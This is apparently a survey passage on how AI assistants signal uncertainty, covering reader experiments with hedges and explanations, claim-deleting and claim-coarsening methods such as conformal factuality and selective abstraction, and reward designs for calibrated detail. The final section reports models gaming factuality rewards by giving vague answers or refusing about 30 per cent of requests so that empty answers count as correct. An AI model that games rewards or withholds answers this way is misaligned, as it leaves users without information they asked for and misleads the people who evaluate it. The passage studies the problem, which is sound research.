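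The results of their first experiment, with 340 people, mostly fit this account. Participants chose among a maze's four exits with the help of an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it highlighted went through a wall. Showing the path led people to accept fewer wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more.

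By the same inequality, an explanation can do harm. If fluent prose raises $p_h$ to 0.95, checking is worth only 0.1, and the reader no longer follows even the drawn path. If a hedge lowers $p_h$ to 0.5, checking is worth 1. A hedge therefore gives readers more reason to use an easy check, while a persuasive paragraph that cannot itself be checked offsets the hedge and discourages checking.

Fok and Weld also describe a case in which the reader needs alternatives. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. If the AI shows only a path to the exit it recommends, the reader cannot tell whether another exit is nearer. The reader could tell if the AI showed the shortest path to each exit. Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture, but it is a good reason for an unsure assistant to give each candidate answer with the evidence for it.

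Even one-sided explanations can help readers catch mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with answers and explanations from GPT-5. The explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. This is the clearest evidence for explaining doubtful answers, although each group had only 20 people. The result fits the theory, because a logic question contains all the information needed to test an argument about it.

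Explanations did not have this benefit for visual puzzles, where participants had to find the missing panel in a pattern. People corrected 16 per cent of wrong answers when they had a written explanation and 38 per cent when they saw the probability the AI gave each option. With groups of 20, the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant. The puzzles and the logic questions also used different models, so the task alone may not explain the difference in results.

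Better models may not write explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well explanations help a judge decide whether an answer is right, mostly using other language models as judges. The most accurate models tended to score among the worst, largely because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training on preferences made this worse in one small model, as the judges rejected 72 per cent of a set of difficult wrong answers before the training but only 60 per cent after it.

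Adding new information to the explanations helped the judges, but rewording them or matching their tone to the model's confidence did not. For factual questions, the new information was the result of an external fact-check. For mathematics, it showed where the answer disagreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. An unsure assistant could use some of its extra words to describe such disagreements. No one has yet tested these improved explanations on human readers.

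### How readers respond to signs of doubt

People have to understand a hedge for it to make them check an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots in the United States, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the AI was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the response was right, and others took it to be the share of the response that was accurate or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

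In the survey, 79 per cent of people considered it important to know that an AI was unsure when it gave medical advice, compared with 59 per cent for everyday questions and 42 per cent for games and entertainment. Almost everyone said they verified answers at least sometimes, mostly by searching online or reading the AI's sources. Asking the AI for its confidence was among the least common methods.

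In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of an answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a dose of blood-pressure medicine. Some answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence about whether sources agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The kind of sign made little difference, and once participants learned whether the answer was right, the sign no longer affected their trust.

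The effect is much weaker than I would expect from the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where "I am not sure" clearly lowered readers' confidence. Their participants judged 40 answers and could compare the wordings, whereas the participants here saw only one. A small label under an answer is also easier to overlook than an opening sentence. Even so, an assistant should not count on a hedge alone to undo the effect of a persuasive explanation.

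More specific warnings may work better. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of responses, one based on good sources and one deliberately limited. Participants trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons. The number rose to 165 after the researchers added truthful notes saying, for example, that a response had no traceable source or left out certain topics. But six of the 21 participants supplied 180 of the judgments, and the notes came close to identifying the better response. Some participants dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion or relied on what they already knew.

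A warning also seems to work better if people act on it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which a health assistant gave 477 people false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

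When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked, and the rest left the false information unverified even though checking it took only one click. An assistant that replaces its explanation with a link therefore helps some readers a great deal and others not at all. The participants who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the study could overstate the effect of an optional button.

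### Different readers, different policies

Readers who already know enough to check an answer may need no explanation. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer at once judged 80 per cent of bare answers correctly, compared with 77 per cent with a one-sided explanation and 62 per cent with arguments for and against. These groups were small, but Zhu and colleagues found something similar when 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics. The students were right 84 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 81 per cent with an explanation. Such readers lose little if an assistant shortens its answers when unsure, and mostly lose time if it lengthens them. If length doesn't depend on confidence, they can use the hedge to decide which answers to check.

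People who thought they might solve the problem with more time gained the most from extra text. They judged 47 per cent of bare answers correctly and 64 per cent of those with arguments for and against. An explanation can let these readers check an answer instead of solving the problem themselves. Shortening answers when the assistant is unsure removes this help, while lengthening them helps if the additions include counterarguments or evidence. Keeping answers the same length regardless of confidence also helps, but only if the usual explanation contains something readers can check.

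The choice is harder for readers who cannot check the answer. People who said they could not solve the problem were right 47 per cent of the time with a bare answer, 51 per cent with a one-sided explanation and 57 per cent with the two-sided text, when guessing would have given 50. A long defence of a doubtful answer is risky for these readers because they have little except its fluency to judge it by. A short answer with a clear hedge is safer, particularly if it names a source or a person who could settle the question. Keeping answers the same length regardless of confidence also gives readers the hedge, but it leaves in the explanation, which may influence them more than the hedge does.

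Some readers want to learn, whether or not they can check the answer. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations could teach people something they can use in later decisions, but none of these experiments measured learning. If answers got shorter when the model was unsure, students would get no explanation on the topics that are hard for the model, and users would lose reasons that some people think they are owed out of respect. If answers got longer instead, students would get the least explanation when the model was sure, which is when its reasons are most likely to be correct. Learners are best served by answers whose length doesn't depend on confidence, because they get an explanation in both cases and a warning when it may be wrong.

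A general warning may not be enough for students. One of the wrong answers that Warren and colleagues used gave acceleration as force multiplied by mass, when it is force divided by mass. A student who believes this will also get later problems of the same kind wrong. If the answer starts with "I am not sure", the student still doesn't know whether to doubt the formula, the arithmetic or the units. One interviewee suggested that the AI bold the parts it is unsure of and ask the reader to check them.

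## Systems that cut or coarsen doubtful claims in a draft

A warning about a whole answer doesn't show the reader which part is doubtful. Some systems instead score every claim in a draft, then delete the doubtful ones or make them less specific. These systems come closest to a working policy of shortening when unsure, though they apply it to single claims instead of whole answers. The theoretical threshold for including a claim relies on calibrated probabilities. These systems use rougher scores and choose a threshold by testing it on answers that someone has already checked.

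### Deleting claims under a statistical guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method called conformal factuality. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. The system scores each claim and deletes those below a threshold, then GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text. The score that worked best counted how many of five additional answers to the same question supported the claim.

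To set the threshold, a developer collects questions like the ones users will ask and checks every claim in the model's answers. For each question, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. Suppose there are nine questions, and their lowest safe thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If $n$ is the number of questions and $\alpha$ is the share of answers that may contain an error, the developer sorts the thresholds and takes the one in position

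$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For 80 per cent of answers to be free of errors, this is position 8, so the threshold is 0.8. A tenth question from the same source has its own lowest safe threshold, which is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps around the other nine. In eight of those ten cases, 0.8 is high enough. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated, but the system has to delete more if they separate true claims from false ones poorly. Stricter targets need more checked questions. Nine support a target of at most 90 per cent, and 99 per cent takes at least 99.

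Under this standard, a single false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong, and only about a quarter of GPT-4's unedited biographies passed. Conformal factuality raised this to about 80 per cent but removed around half the claims. On questions people had typed into Google and on mathematics problems, GPT-4 started at about 75 per cent. Raising that by some 15 points meant removing about a quarter of the claims from the Google answers and about a tenth from the mathematics answers.

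The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. If half the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones, the system could meet its 80 per cent target with 98 per cent of answers in the first group free of errors and 62 per cent in the second. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of checked questions. With sets of 25, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. The guarantee can fail if users start asking different kinds of questions.

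Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested that last weakness on open models that had reference texts. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some of the true claims with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Adding such false claims to the calibration data restored the share to the target, but many more answers were then empty. An empty answer counts as error-free, so a system can meet the guarantee by deleting every claim.

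Deleting claims can also mislead the user when every remaining claim is true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added that it could not tell which one the user meant. The edited answer describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. The user no longer learns that the answer may be about the wrong man, and loses the list of candidates that an unsure assistant should give.

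*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the original method tests each claim independently, so it can delete one step of an argument and keep another that depends on it.

### Keeping what several answers have in common

Deleting a doubtful claim loses useful information when part of the claim is right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT three times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It gave 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month.

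Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), draws several answers and then asks a model to state what they have in common, or to reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. Here the result is "1958". Drawing more answers, or allowing more randomness in each, makes the answers more varied and so the result coarser.

Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on about 12,000 factual questions, each with acceptable answers at several levels of detail. The medium-sized version of PaLM 2 normally got 50 per cent wrong. Telling the model it could say "I don't know" cut errors to 35 to 37 per cent, but it then declined to answer about 20 per cent of the questions. DRAG reduced errors by a similar amount while declining only 7 per cent. About 20 per cent of its answers were correct but coarse, compared with 5 per cent under the other methods.

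The benefit was largest for little-known subjects, where the model often had some relevant information but not the exact answer. Some of the benefit may come from guessing, because coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model can answer "Russia" when asked where someone with a Russian-sounding name was born. DRAG also cannot catch a mistake that all the samples share, as sometimes happened in the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues.

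### Selective abstraction, step by step

DRAG suits questions with one short answer. Goren and colleagues apply a similar principle to long answers with a method they call *selective abstraction*:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It splits the draft into atomic claims, such as "George Cukor was born on 4 August 1899".
3. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions and scores those too. Each version has to be true if the one before it is true, and the last option is to delete the claim.
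5. The system keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold.
6. The model turns the surviving claims back into continuous text.

Suppose the scores for the birth date of the film director Cukor are 40 for "4 August 1899", 45 for "August 1899", 70 for "1899" and 99 for "the 1890s". The biography gives the year if the threshold is 60, but only the decade if it is 75.

The table shows what happened to a real draft about Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. "Information kept" is the coverage measure explained below.

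| Threshold | What the text says about his birth | Unsupported claims | Information kept | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the draft) | 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota | 70% | 100% | about 300 |
| 75 | The 1890s in St. Paul, Minnesota | 38% | 68% | about 190 |
| 98 | The 1890s | 17% | 18% | about 80 |

Cukor was born in New York on 7 July 1899. Coarsening therefore corrected the birth date, but at the threshold of 75 the text still gave the wrong city and a date of death ten years too late. At 98, the system had removed *The Philadelphia Story*, one of his best-known films, but still connected him with *Woman of the Year*, which George Stevens directed. The text also includes the true but unnecessary statement that Cukor was "an older adult" at the end of his life.

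Deleting or coarsening one claim could make another hard to understand, for instance if a later sentence refers to an event that has been removed. Goren and colleagues checked for this in ten biographies containing 619 claims. In 114 cases, one claim depended on another for context, and an edit made the dependent claim unclear in only four of these.

### Measuring what an edit costs

*Risk* is the share of claims in a text that the evidence does not support, or one minus factual precision. *Coverage* is the share of the draft's information that remains. To calculate it, the researchers need a number for how much information a claim contains, and they base this on how far the claim narrows down the possibilities:

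$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of people who fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of all people})}$$

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70 per cent of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

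This measure gives rarer facts more weight whatever the user wanted to know, so Cukor's street address would count for more than the fact that he directed films. The counts are also rough. When an AI agent with web access estimated the same quantities for 500 claims, its estimates correlated with the Wikidata counts at 0.75.

Each threshold gives one pair of risk and coverage values. Plotting all the pairs produces a *risk-coverage curve*, and a smaller area under the curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Goren and colleagues used this area to compare selective abstraction with plain deletion. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 biography requests and on 76 questions from LongFact, a benchmark covering subjects such as astronomy and biology.

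Selective abstraction had the smaller area for every model on both benchmarks. The largest improvement was 35.61 per cent, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where the area fell from 0.116 to 0.075. The average improvement was 21 per cent on biographies and 13 per cent on LongFact.

Most of this advantage seems to come from coarsening claims one at a time, not from the ordered series of versions. In a simpler variant, the model rewrote each doubtful claim once instead of choosing from a series. Selective abstraction improved on this variant by only 7 per cent on biographies and 8 per cent on LongFact, and one model did very slightly worse with it on biographies.

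The other five alternatives each produced a single result, not a curve, so the researchers compared risk at equal coverage. DRAG, adapted to long answers, left 16 percentage points more unsupported claims than selective abstraction on biographies and 26 points more on LongFact. Separate drafts of a long answer may mention different facts, which gives DRAG less shared content to use. Chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its own draft with further questions, did worse than selective abstraction by 16 and 21 points, respectively. The remaining three relied on prompts.

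### Prompting alone

Scoring and rewriting dozens of claims takes time. In a test on ten biographies, the larger open model gpt-oss-120b took 109 seconds to produce an ordinary answer and 281 seconds with selective abstraction. With a threshold of 80, selective abstraction reduced the share of unsupported claims from 81 to 64 per cent. To avoid the delay, a developer might prefer to put the whole policy into one instruction.

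Goren and colleagues told the models to answer at a level of detail that matched their uncertainty. At equal coverage, this left 12 points more unsupported claims than selective abstraction on biographies and 10 points more on LongFact. Asking the model to revise its finished draft by removing or coarsening claims it was unsure of did somewhat better, with gaps of 11 and 4 points. Repeating that revision up to four times widened the gaps to about 19 and 18 points.

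GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, was an exception to these averages on LongFact. Its gap from the full procedure was 1.7 points with the first instruction and only 0.04 with a single revision, so one extra prompt did almost as well. On biographies, it still did worse than with the full procedure, by 14 and 11 points.

Naming a confidence level in the prompt worked poorly. The researchers told two open models to include only information they were at least 10, 50 or 90 per cent confident about, and also tried the same numbers in the instruction to revise. Higher numbers should have produced shorter and more accurate biographies, but the results clustered together, with no consistent drop in risk and coverage as the number rose. The test used only 36 biographies, but it suggests that a developer cannot adjust the policy just by changing the number in the prompt.

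The models had the necessary information. When gpt-oss-120b scored a list of its own claims, the scores had a discrimination of 0.74, about as good as the best figures for token probabilities in other studies. The model seems to need a separate step that compares each score with the threshold. P(True) did well on trivia in work by Steyvers and colleagues but had a discrimination of only 0.35 here, worse than chance, so a method that works on short answers may fail on claims from a long one.

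Prompts may work better for short questions. In the experiments by Yona and colleagues, asking PaLM 2 to match its level of detail to its uncertainty made its answers coarser. None of these models had special training for the task.

### Choosing a threshold for a target risk

A developer who uses selective abstraction still has to pick a threshold. Goren and colleagues base their method for picking it on split conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind conformal factuality, but apply it to claims instead of whole answers. For each claim in a set of checked answers, they find the lowest threshold at which the system would choose a true version. If the original claim is true, that threshold is zero. They sort these thresholds and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is now the number of claims and $\alpha$ is the target risk.

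They repeated the procedure 100 times for each model and benchmark, using 30 per cent of the questions to set the threshold. The risk on the remaining questions was close to the target on average, but varied somewhat between runs. When they set the threshold on LongFact and applied it to biographies, the results were less favourable, but the risk still roughly followed the target.

The same percentage is a much weaker guarantee in selective abstraction than in conformal factuality. With $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, Mohri and Hashimoto's method allows one answer in ten to contain a false claim, whereas selective abstraction allows one claim in ten to be false. That is five false claims in an answer of 50 claims, which is about the length of GPT-5.2's biographies. The calculation also treats claims as interchangeable, although a model that knows little about a person will probably get several claims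 about that person wrong. A user who asks about an obscure subject may therefore get an answer in which far more than one claim in ten is false.

### What the reader sees

Neither conformal factuality nor selective abstraction shows readers where it has edited a draft. For biographies, the conformal factuality prompt tells GPT-4 to admit that it does not know enough only when no claims are left. One athlete's biography lost every claim, and the new text suggested using a search engine. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and award nominations, but the new text reads as if it were complete. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users about the edits in high-stakes settings, but their rewriting prompt asks only for a fluent text based on the remaining claims.

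In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed AI answers to 148 people. Some answers had their doubtful parts highlighted, removed or made vague, while others had their reliable parts highlighted or had no marking. People trusted the AI more when the doubtful parts were removed or made vague, and they did not rate those answers as worse.

That trust was largely deserved, because the researchers used human fact-checks to decide what was doubtful and corrected the edited texts by hand. An automatic system would leave some errors in, so the same increase in trust could do harm. Do and Geyer marked each removal with two dots in square brackets. Most of the six people they had interviewed beforehand preferred this to a longer notice or none. The mark adds almost no length and lets readers see that something is missing, although they can't tell what it was.

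Coarsening often saves few words. In one of Do and Geyer's examples, someone's move "to Paris in 1950" becomes a move "to another country in the 1950s", which is two words longer. In the tests of selective abstraction, a threshold of 90 cut the share of unsupported claims in an answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak from 26 to 14 per cent, but shortened the text only from about 290 words to about 260. Because these systems reduce detail more than length, a reader cannot judge from an answer's length how much the system has changed.

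More accurate answers are not always more useful. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 compare 100 edited answers with unedited ones and judge which would help the user more. It preferred the edited answer in 58 cases and the unedited one in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with it on 25. But for drafts by GPT-5.2, it preferred the unedited answers by 12 to 3. These were often about as accurate as the edited ones and gave more detail. As models make fewer mistakes, there is less to gain from coarsening their answers, so the threshold should fall.

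All these tests of selective abstraction used encyclopedic facts, where a claim is either supported or not. There are only a few examples for advice. In one, a user asks why a friend has not replied for three days after an argument. gpt-oss-120b's draft suggests that the friend might be upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. With a threshold of 75, selective abstraction changes this to "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

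The edit fails because the system scores each possibility separately. The same would happen to the list of likely causes of the houseplant's yellow leaves, because no single cause is probable enough to pass the threshold, although the list as a whole is. To avoid this, a system would have to identify claims that are alternative answers to one question and score them together.

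## Training a model to fit detail to confidence

Editing a draft claim by claim can more than double the time an answer takes. A developer could instead train the model to choose a suitable level of detail as it writes, either by showing it examples of good answers or by rewarding the better of its own attempts. With both methods, the developer must decide how sure the model should be before it states something, and that decision is often implicit in a formula.

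### Examples from the model's own agreement

Ellinger and Groh built training examples from models' own answers. They took 1,640 well-known people, set a tenth of them aside for testing, and asked four models when and where the others were born and died. Each model answered every question 20 times. The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 answers shared. By this rule, Gemma 4 31B should say that the film director David Lean died in "April 1991", because all 20 of its answers gave that month but too few agreed on the day. If at least 16 answers gave a usable date or place but no value was shared by 16, the target was "I don't know".

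The same rule gives different models different targets. For the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, 22 per cent of the targets were "I don't know" and only 3 per cent were exact dates. For Gemma, the largest, 2 per cent were "I don't know" and 30 per cent were exact dates. The training therefore teaches a model to express what it already knows and does not supply new facts.

But answers can agree and still be wrong. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, yet all 20 of Gemma's answers put his birth in 1898, and the trained model gives that year too.

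To check whether the agreed values mattered, the researchers also trained the smallest model on single answers of its own, reworded in the same way. That made it slightly worse than before.

### A score for detail

Accuracy alone is a poor test of this training, because a model can raise it by being vague. Reducing every date from the untrained LFM model to a century would raise its accuracy on dates from 14 to 87 per cent. Ellinger and Groh therefore use a utility score that gives 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong answer and an information gain between 0 and 1 for a right one. For dates, they assume that a reader starts with a range of 1,000 years, and they measure how far the answer narrows it:

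$$G = \frac{\log(1000 / \text{width in years})}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

An exact date has a gain of 1 and a year has a gain of 0.54. Suppose a model is 50 per cent sure of someone's exact date of birth and 90 per cent sure of the year. The exact date scores an expected $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0$, the same as saying "I don't know". The year scores $0.9 \times 0.54 - 0.1 \approx 0.39$, so the model should give the year. It should switch to the exact date only if its confidence in that date exceeds about 69 per cent.

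An answer beats "I don't know" when its probability of being right is above $1/(1+G)$, so the score demands more confidence for vaguer answers:

| Answer | Gain if right | Confidence needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

The training examples do not quite match this score, because they require 80 per cent agreement at every level. If agreement equals the chance of being right, an answer naming a century with 80 per cent agreement has an expected score of −0.06, so "I don't know" would be the better target. Still, 80 per cent gave the best average score of the four cutoffs the researchers compared.

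The score also penalizes lists of candidates. "Possibly York or Bath" gets −1 even if one of the two is right, because the scoring system cannot match the answer to a single place. A model trained directly on this score would learn to give a less specific answer or abstain when unsure, but never to name alternatives.

### What the training changed

The table shows average utility, multiplied by 100, for the people set aside for testing. "Best single level" means the untrained model's answers, all cut to the same level of detail, such as the year or the country. The researchers chose that level afterwards to get the highest score.

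| Model | Dates: before | Dates: after | Dates: best single level | Places: before | Places: after | Places: best single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

Training improved all four models on dates and the three smaller ones on places. The gains look smaller when compared with using the best single level of detail for every answer. For LFM, training did no better on dates than always giving only the century. For Gemma, always giving only the year would have scored almost twice as high as training. DRAG beat training on places for Ministral and Qwen, though it had to combine 20 samples for each answer.

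Much of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes, so it depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead of −1, training would have lowered all four models' scores on places and Qwen's score on dates.

The training also made Gemma much less cautious on other kinds of question. Asked about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, it declined to answer about half the time before training and 3 per cent of the time after. Its right answers rose from 25 to 36 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 24 to 61 per cent. One likely reason is that Gemma could already answer questions about the famous people in the training set well, so its training included few examples of "I don't know". The three smaller models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones after training.

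To check whether the models had learned to coarsen the right answers, Ellinger and Groh compared the questions on which the untrained model had been least confident with those on which it had been most confident. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model was more likely to give a coarser answer on the low-confidence questions, with odds between 1.3 and 11.3 times as high. A model that coarsens 10 per cent of its high-confidence answers would therefore coarsen between about 13 and 56 per cent of its low-confidence ones. The link between coarsening and confidence was sometimes weak, and on questions about common misconceptions it was not always statistically significant after adjusting for the length and granularity of the original answer.

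In the same study, word count was only a partial measure of granularity. Two people compared pairs of answers and judged whether the trained model's answer was finer, coarser or equally fine. For the 162 pairs they could rank, a rule based on word count matched their judgements 64 per cent of the time. Always guessing "equal" would have matched 49 per cent of the time. Combining word count with an automatic measure of granularity raised the match to 70 per cent.

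### Rewards for long answers

Each example above contains one fact. In a long answer, the number of facts can also vary, so no single text is the correct target. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target text, only a score for each answer the model writes.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. An automatic system splits each answer into $T$ claims and counts the $F$ claims that a web search supports. The reward is

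$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu Q$$

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. $Q$ is 1 if another model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

Suppose one answer has 9 supported claims out of 10, another has 20 out of 30, and the two are equal in quality. The short answer scores higher on the first term, at 0.818 against 0.645. The long answer scores higher on the second by $\lambda \ln(21/10)$, or $0.742\lambda$. The long answer therefore gets the higher reward once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.23, although a third of its claims are unsupported.

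The same formula determines when one more claim is worth adding. If the new claim has a probability $p$ of being supported, it raises the expected reward when

$$p > \frac{F/(T+1)}{1 + \lambda\,(T+2)\,\ln\frac{F+2}{F+1}}$$

For the answer with 9 supported claims out of 10, this threshold is 0.82 when $\lambda$ is 0, 0.73 when it is 0.1 and 0.38 when it is 1. The more weight $\lambda$ gives to detail, the less sure the model has to be of a claim to include it.

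This threshold depends on how accurate the rest of the answer is, whereas the one in the earlier theoretical calculation depended on the harm of an error and the value of a correct claim. If only 5 of the first 10 claims are supported, the threshold at $\lambda = 0$ falls from 0.82 to 0.45. The model can therefore include more doubtful claims without lowering its reward on subjects it knows poorly, where such claims would do a reader the most harm.

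Chen and colleagues tried several weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4o, as judge, chose the answer over the original model's.

| Weights | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0$ | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0$ | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
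| $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The main model was trained with no weight on detail. It made about 40 claims per answer, compared with 46 for the original model, with about 11 fewer unsupported claims and between 5 and 6 more supported ones. An earlier stage of training on examples had cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer. Answers grew longer again during reinforcement learning, then levelled off.

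Every weight they tried is below 0.23, so none of these rewards would give the higher score to the answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 in the example. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1, with the quality term in place, added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones. That is worthwhile if an error does twice as much harm as a correct claim does good, but not if it does ten times as much. All the checks were automatic because human fact-checking was too expensive.

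### The hidden threshold for abstaining

The threshold is easier to see for questions with short answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, so the model is encouraged to guess whenever $p$ is above 0.1, even when it expects to be wrong almost nine times in ten.

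The results for one model, Qwen3-4B, are close to what this threshold implies. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, training cut wrong answers from 71 to 13 per cent and right answers from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent. The trained model therefore answered about 15 per cent of the questions and got roughly one in eight of those right. On easier trivia, wrong answers fell from 66 to 29 per cent, while right answers rose from 34 to 45 per cent.

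More generally, if declining earns $a$ and a wrong answer loses $w$, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{a+w}{1+w}$$

A developer could get the 0.7 threshold from the earlier calculation by keeping the 0.1 reward for declining and subtracting 2 for each wrong answer. If there is no reward for declining and no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this incentive to guess as a weakness of the standard reward for training models to reason.

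The learned caution was also fragile. In one test, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues left that instruction out of all the test prompts, the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether. They recommend that developers keep the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's question.

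A developer can also have the model state its confidence with each answer, then reward both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. A common one penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If an answer is right 60 per cent of the time, stating 60 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 100 per cent gives 0.40. This kind of reward has no term for length, so it suits a developer who wants the model to hedge honestly without its answers getting longer or shorter when it is unsure.

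### How training goes wrong

A model can satisfy a factuality reward by becoming vague. After Ellinger and Groh's training, LFM answered that the *Henriade*, an epic poem by Voltaire, "was written by a French author". That is true, and better than the untrained model's wrong answer, Jean Racine, but someone who asks who wrote a poem probably wants a name. The researchers also tested fixed replies such as "was written by an author", which they counted as always correct. Their comparison rule ranks any correct answer above any wrong one, and under it these empty replies won more often than they lost against all four trained models.

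In long answers, the more common problem is that the model writes less. Wang and colleagues gave a long answer a reward of 1 only if every claim in it was supported, and subtracted up to 0.2 for lack of detail and up to 0.2 for formatting errors. If each claim is independently right 95 per cent of the time, a 5-claim answer that loses the full 0.2 for lack of detail has an expected reward of $0.95^5 - 0.2 = 0.57$, while a detailed answer with 20 claims has one of $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. If each claim is right 99 per cent of the time, the detailed answer has the higher expected reward, 0.82 compared with 0.75. In this example, the reward favours the short answer unless each claim is at least about 98 per cent likely to be right, so it encourages the model to shorten its answers when it is even slightly unsure.

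Training reduced the average number of claims in Qwen3-4B's answers from 16.6 to 8.0 for biographies and from 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact. The share of biographies with no unsupported claims rose from 5 to 44 per cent, but this overstates the gain in useful answers. The trained model refused about 30 per cent of biography requests, and these refusals counted as correct because they contain no claims.

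Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore the lost detail. One was to reward the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This did little, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers. The other was to reward the number of claims, which made the answers longer but also the least accurate of the versions compared. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a strict reward for supported sentences made answers much shorter within a few training steps. The paper proposes rewarding a model for covering what an answer to the particular question should contain.

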